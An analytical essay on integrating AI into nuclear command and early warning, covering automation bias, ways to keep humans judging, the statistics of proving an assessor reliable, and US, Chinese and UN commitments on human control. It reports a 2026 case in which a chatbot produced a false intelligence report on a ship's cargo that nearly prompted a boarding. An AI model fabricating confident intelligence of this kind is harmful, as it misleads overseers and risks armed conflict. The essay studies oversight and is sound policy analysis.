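The planners of the Minab strike knew that they were using Maven, but Jack Shanahan is concerned about influence that is harder to notice. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) said that the most capable AI models increase the familiar risk of automation bias and add a more insidious one, "epistemic capture", in which AI can shape what commanders believe to be true before any decision reaches them. He had warned a year earlier that the people at the end of the chain may not know that AI played any part.

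Lillis and Cohen's CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), describes a case from the spring of 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays that the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

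Four sources said the US military was preparing to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence only shortly before the operation and discovered that it came from a chatbot. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

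Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision: an analyst used the chatbot, and officers acted on the report. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers are used to trusting reports in the standard format, and the format hid the reason to doubt this one.

A briefing of this kind could affect how an officer assesses a missile warning without touching the early-warning system. A false report that the other side was preparing to attack could make a calm month look like a crisis. In the earlier worked example, that change raised the chance that an alarm was real from 0.05% to 37%. An officer might then overrule the AI that assessed the alarm but still rely on an account of the political situation that another AI had distorted.

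The problem is worse if both AI systems have read the same false report, because their agreement adds almost no evidence. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call a related danger "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who all depend on the same models lose the variety of thinking that would let someone notice what the models miss. Labels showing which parts of a report came from AI, with links to the original intelligence, would help and might have led someone to check the ship's cargo before aircraft took off. But labels become less useful once most reports carry one.

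### Ways to keep people judging

Researchers have tested several remedies in other fields, but there is no public evidence that any has been tested in nuclear warning. All of them have to fit into the time available, which Barrett and colleagues put at about 20 minutes for an attack by land-based missiles and three minutes for an attack from nearby submarines.

A second AI model can be used to argue against the alarm. It receives the same alarm and background as the first, with instructions to look for innocent explanations and the quickest way to test each. During the false alarm of June 1980, such a model could have pointed out that the command posts were receiving different numbers. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they could not read. They were right 88% of the time when two language models argued for opposing answers, and 60%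 of the time without help. That is encouraging, but the people had plenty of time, and the stories contained the correct answers. A model instructed to oppose every alarm will also oppose a real one, so the officer can learn only from the facts it presents that he can check, not from its objection.

**The officer judges first.** The officer records his own estimate before he sees the AI's, so that its answer can't influence his first look at the evidence. Computers have to process raw sensor data before anyone can read them, but he could see each sensor's report separately before the AI combines them. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers from an AI when its advice was delayed, or when they had to decide first, than when they saw its answer and an explanation at once. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. But a 2022 study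 of 19 veterinary radiologists, led by Riccardo Fogliato, found that those who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

Some officers receive sensor reports through separate equipment that doesn't use AI, and can telephone the radar crews. The best evidence for having this separate channel comes from the direct data feeds of 1979, which gave officials good reason within a minute to doubt the reported attack, and from the Patriot crew that had no such link. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) proposes a related barrier, in which early-warning systems have no direct connection to the systems that authorise nuclear use and a person has to carry the information across. This would stop an error from spreading automatically, but it would do little to catch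 the error if the person had no independent information and copied what the first system displayed.

An AI's assessment can include a probability and the main reasons for doubt. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that when a language model's answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, users agreed with them less often and answered more accurately themselves. But confident wording can undo this benefit. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated how accurate language models were, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. Stating a probability also helps only if it is accurate, and nobody can confirm that for real attacks.

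Instructors can have officers work with the AI in exercises and sometimes make it give wrong advice. In a small 2008 experiment with a simulated process plant, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that people who had experienced such failures in training checked the machine's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Exercises should also include correct advice that looks strange, or officers may learn to reject whatever surprises them. Shanahan considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, because no simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

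Nobody has published timings for any of these in a warning centre. The minutes below are rough estimates.

| Design | Minutes during an alarm | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| A case against the alarm | 1–2, to read it and check one fact | A second model, preferably from another developer |
| The officer judges first | About 1, less if the AI works meanwhile | Good advice that officers reject |
| A channel without AI | About 1 for each call | Separate equipment and trained staff |
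| Stated uncertainty | A few seconds | Extensive testing of the probabilities |
| Practice with wrong outputs | None | Training time, and a risk that exercise data reach live screens |

The first three would take three or four minutes if done one after another. An attack by land-based missiles leaves enough time for that, but in an attack from nearby submarines it would use up all the time available. Two officers could share the work, one reading the case against the alarm while the other telephones a radar site. For the shortest warnings, only the preparations made beforehand would help much.

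### What AI assistance could add

AI could also give people more time to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* counts this among the stabilising uses of AI, since software can quickly process large volumes of satellite, radar and signals intelligence. Past false alarms support the idea. During the November 1979 false alarm, officials needed almost six minutes to reach a firm conclusion. If software had compared the feeds and searched the test schedule in one minute, people would have had almost five more to check the result. In 1995 a search of government files might have found Norway's launch notice, which never reached the Russian radar crews.

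An AI assistant could also correct people's mistakes. The computers aboard the Vincennes recorded that the airliner was climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. Software that pointed out the contradiction might have made the crew hesitate. Banning AI would mean losing these benefits and leaving officers with their existing weaknesses.

An AI that looked only for innocent explanations could still alarm an officer, because finding none would also be evidence. Suppose it finds an innocent explanation for 80% of false alarms and never invents one for a real attack. If it finds none, the odds of a real attack become five times higher. In the worked example's crisis month, the chance that the alarm is real would rise from 37% to about 75%. That increase would be correct on those assumptions, but it would depend entirely on how thorough the search had been.

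A fluent model might also produce a plausible innocent explanation when an attack is real. If it did so in half of all real attacks, such an explanation would lower the chance of a real attack in the crisis month only from 37% to about 27%. The officer would need to know whether this particular explanation was true. If the explanation was a repair at a radar station, he could telephone the station and ask.

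## What proof of reliability is possible, and what do governments allow?

A telephone call can establish whether one explanation for a single alarm is correct. Before the armed forces rely on any assessor, human or machine, they also need to know how often it misjudges alarms. If errors are meant to be very rare, measuring the error rate takes more alarms than any country will ever have.

### How many alarms a proof takes

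An assessor with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of judging n independent alarms without a mistake. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians commonly treat this rate as the upper limit at 95% confidence, because an assessor with a higher rate would probably have made a mistake by then. After 300 alarms without a mistake, the upper limit is about 1%.

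The same rule gives how many error-free alarms a standard requires. The last column assumes two serious alarms a year, which was the most threat assessment conferences NORAD held in any year from 1977 to 1983.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free alarms needed | Years at two alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |

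A single mistake along the way would raise the last requirement to about 47,000 alarms.

At two alarms a year, a standard of one wrong assessment per 10,000 alarms allows one error every 5,000 years on average, while a standard of 1 in 100 allows one every 50 years. Whether one error every 50 years is tolerable depends on what leaders do after a wrong assessment.

False alarms also test only whether an assessor would mistake a false alarm for an attack. An assessor that dismissed every alarm would get all 30,000 right. The record contains no real attacks, so it puts no limit on how often an assessor would miss one.

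A rule-based program needs less testing than an advanced machine-learning system, because engineers can read its rules. The machine-learning system's knowledge is held in a vast set of numbers, and according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, people generally can't turn these into comprehensible rules by examining them. Tests are therefore the main evidence that such a system is reliable.

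### Human crews face the same arithmetic

No warning crew has ever been shown to meet the 1 in 10,000 standard either. Between 1977 and 1983 NORAD's officers held 999 conferences on possible threats, and none led to a missile attack conference. If the conferences are treated as independent trials, that record shows an error rate below about 0.3%. With some 143 conferences a year, an error rate close to that limit would still mean a mistaken escalation every two or three years. Only six of the warnings were serious enough for a threat assessment conference, and six trials without an error rule out only error rates above 39%.

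The longer record is not much better as proof. More than 60 years without a launch on a false warning suggests that the yearly chance of one is below about 5%, but if one had happened, the record might not have survived.

Crews could work through simulated alarms instead. At five minutes each, 30,000 alarms would take one crew 2,500 hours, or more than 300 eight-hour days. Dividing the alarms among 100 crews would be quicker but would measure the average crew, and the worst crew might be on duty when a serious alarm occurs. Identical copies of a software model can take the test in parallel, and the result applies to all of them. But every copy will also make the same mistakes, and engineers have to repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

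It would be unfair to reject AI for lacking proof that people have never supplied either. Comparing the two is much easier. Suppose officers misjudge 5% of a set of simulated alarms and an AI misjudges 2%. With about 600 alarms each, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting it would show which was better on those alarms, but not whether either was good enough.

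### Why simulated alarms fall short

Software can easily generate 30,000 simulated alarms, but the 3 ÷ n rule holds only if they represent real ones. Suppose that one real alarm in 1,000 is of a kind nobody thought to simulate, and that the AI gets half of those wrong. Its true error rate is then at least 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, even if it passes every simulated alarm. Simulating more alarms of the familiar kinds won't reveal the problem. To show from experience that the missing kinds make up fewer than 1 in 10,000 real alarms, engineers would need about 30,000 real alarms, which simulation was meant to make unnecessary.

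The alarms must also be independent. If designers produce 30,000 cases by changing the missile counts and dates in 50 scripts, the test may be worth little more than one with 50 cases. Shanahan thinks no simulation captures the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis. An assessor could therefore do well when tested alone and fail once it is connected to the rest of the command system.

Using two assessors reduces the testing needed only if their errors can be shown to be independent. If they are, two error rates of 1 in 100 multiply to 1 in 10,000, and each assessor needs just 300 alarms without an error. Showing independence by observing that the two rarely fail together again takes about 30,000 alarms. The best substitute is an argument from the design, for example that the two share no computer, data or training. Requiring both to agree also makes it more likely that a real attack will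 be missed.

### What METR's success rates measure

The best-known measure of AI progress uses a far lower standard. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It reports the length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. These thresholds suit METR's purpose of tracking progress from one model to the next, but a warning assessor that was right 80% of the time would misjudge one alarm in five.

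A long time horizon at 50% reliability is no evidence that a model makes very few mistakes on short tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on half of all ten-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. It would then reach 80% on tasks of about three hours and 99.99% only on tasks of about five seconds. The assumption of a constant failure rate is crude, and METR's tasks are mostly software work, not missile warnings.

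### What governments have promised

No government has published a required error rate for assessing warnings, though the secret rules for certifying nuclear systems may contain one. Governments' public commitments cover which tasks people must keep.

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it reach the assessment of warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Political control" of nuclear weapons | Not addressed |
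| American, British and French paper, July 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Probably |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Nearly the same | Probably |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | Not directly |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | NC3 systems as a whole | Yes |
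| Russian report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | A "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear |
| American report to the same conference, 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Probably |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | AI in general, in the Chinese text | Unclear |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as an American official described it | "Any military decisions" that AI makes | Only if an assessment counts as a decision |

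The most important word in the American promise of 2022 to keep a human in the loop is "informing". Assessing a missile warning informs the president's decision, so the promise seems to cover that work. Herbert Lin, however, finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning information at all. Even if it does, an officer who merely watches an AI assess the warning might satisfy the promise.

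Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that he suggested a pledge against AI making nuclear decisions in mid-2021, when he worked at the White House. He recalled that Pentagon officials found the idea weird, and that it got into the review almost because they had bigger problems to deal with. The sentence's origin doesn't settle the point. The Trump administration has kept the key word. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026) quotes both reports that Russia and the United States wrote in 2026 for a conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. It also notes that the 2023 draft of an American declaration on military AI contained similar nuclear language, which the published version omitted.

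Biden and Xi's narrower statement calls for human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI could assess every warning without breaching it. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the White House at the time, would not call it an agreement and said it was only the same sentence in two accounts of a meeting. India's delegate similarly told the United Nations in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

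American law leans towards using AI in early warning. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) under the title "Sense of Congress", which denotes an opinion rather than a command. But the text, as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, declares it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, says it allows AI in early warning while reserving decisions such as nuclear use for people. Vaddi adds that Congress encouraged machine learning for combining sensor data and intelligence. But he reads "positive human actions" as stricter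 than the earlier pledges in one respect, since it might require a human act from each commander who carries out an order, not only from the president.

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including early warning, and urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, with the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

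A state could vote against the resolution and still favour human control. Three of the six nuclear states that voted no, the United States, Britain and France, had already made their own promises about human control, and Russia described a similar policy in its report of May 2026. The American delegation objected to a companion text on military AI because it feared a global regime with central control over the technology. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the nuclear vote as consistent with that outlook.

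### The American and Chinese talks of late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. The Chinese account said that AI must stay under human control. The American account announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The arrangements include no way to enforce or verify them (War on the Rocks, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China AI dialogue had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. That could eventually help with proving reliability, though he did not mention missile warning.

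The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, attributed to Xi only a general wish to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so Bessent's account is weak evidence of what China accepted.

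The incident channel may help contextual judgement more than any of the pledges. An assessor could learn from it that a strange event came from a malfunctioning AI system, just as Norway's launch notice in 1995 would have explained the rocket to the radar crews if it had reached them. As in 1995, the message would help only if someone passed it on in time.

Neither side could check whether the other was keeping a stricter promise. Lin argues that arms control worked partly because satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, whereas computers run indoors, where satellites can't observe them. On-site inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing without viewing the code actually running on it, and a government could disguise that code's purpose.

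### China's approach to false alarms

China may be moving towards the kind of system that is hardest to prove reliable. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), an April article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, concludes that China probably lacks the safeguard of dual phenomenology, which requires two different types of sensor to confirm an attack. China does have both types. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that it uses infrared satellites and several large radars to detect incoming missiles, so that it can strike back before the first warhead explodes.

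Their doubt comes from what Chinese specialists write. Researchers linked to the armed forces have designed software that combines data from many sensors into one assessment, sometimes using machine learning. Several Chinese analysts expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and to leave more time for decisions. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical works on AI found that their writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing real threats. More recently, an official publication praised the head of a missile-force research office for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

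Richter and Tom acknowledge that merging sensor data reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if one fails. But an officer who sees only the merged result can't tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected an attack. Without that independent check, proof of reliability depends almost entirely on one piece of software.

The evidence is indirect. Richter and Tom say that outsiders cannot judge China's rules with high confidence, and such rules might never appear in a technical journal. Some Chinese officers know the danger. In 2021, a writer in the armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom would change their assessment if they found that merged verdicts were only advisory, or that separate programs assessed the data from each type of sensor.

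### Which uses could go ahead without proof?

Lin offers six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky. The more of them a use meets, the more sense it makes, but he doesn't combine them into a score because they measure different things. The conditions give different results for two jobs in missile warning.

| Lin's condition | Filtering false tracks | Assessing an attack warning |
|---|---|---|
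| Mistakes matter little | Not if it hides a missile | No |
| Business uses something similar | Partly, in sorting sensor data | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Some, in peacetime | Minutes at most |
| The right answer is clear | Usually, after the event | For false alarms only |
| The rest works without the AI | Yes, if operators can see all tracks | Yes, if officers keep direct sensor feeds |
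| Someone can contain the worst failure | Yes, if radar checks the result | Only if leaders wait |

The condition about clear answers is the most relevant to proving reliability. Lin names judging intent as a task that fits AI poorly because it is subjective, and assessing an attack warning includes judging intent. The conditions are useful for ranking uses, but they set no threshold for how many must be met. Two of the six also depend on how the armed forces build the system around the AI, so a government could better satisfy the conditions without improving the model.

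McGuire instead wants AI throughout NC3, including early warning, with the president alone making the first decision to use nuclear weapons. Once such weapons were in use, he expects that AI might make many decisions, perhaps even some about further nuclear strikes. Reserving the first decision for the president is a clear rule that matches the Biden–Xi statement, but the early-warning AI would still have to be proven reliable. Suppose it wrongly reports an attack in 1 alarm out of 1,000 and the president would act on half of those false reports. The president's judgement would cut the risk only to 1 in 2,000. If the president relied on the report entirely, as automation bias might encourage, the risk would not fall at all. McGuire says that systems must be secure, safe and reliable, and he calls this a challenge without clear solutions.

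The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Reviewers can look for faults before alarms expose them. In 1980, a reviewer reading the design of NORAD's communications could have noticed that no program compared outgoing messages with the data they were based on. Reviewers can also check whether two supposedly independent assessors share computers or data, which testing is bad at finding.

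AI makes such reviews harder. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that past reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer hold, including that people can adequately test the technology. A reviewer can inspect the system around a language model far more easily than the model itself, and would have to repeat the review after each major update. A review might therefore find dozens of faults without showing that the remaining error rate was below 1 in 10,000. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes adding independent audits and regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations.

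### Making mistakes less dangerous

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, also wants nuclear states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution on the danger of keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert. Giving up prompt retaliation would reduce the proof required, because leaders who wait instead of launching on warning can recognize a false report, usually within half an hour. A government might then accept one wrong assessment in 100 alarms instead of one in 10,000, and would need 300 representative alarms instead of 30,000 to prove reliability.

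Even 300 serious alarms would take 150 years to collect, so engineers would still depend on simulations. But an alarm that nobody had thought to simulate would be less likely to end in a nuclear launch. A country can also adopt this posture alone and benefit without checking anyone else's computers, because the posture lowers the chance that the country itself will launch by mistake.

A government can accept waiting only if it expects enough of its weapons, and someone with authority to use them, to survive an attack. The United States relies mostly on submarines for this, and AI may make them easier to find. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and thinks the country can't count on hiding them over the next five to ten years. Vaddi doubts that the oceans will soon become transparent. If McGuire is right, AI could push leaders back towards quick decisions on warning, which require the most reliable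 assessments.
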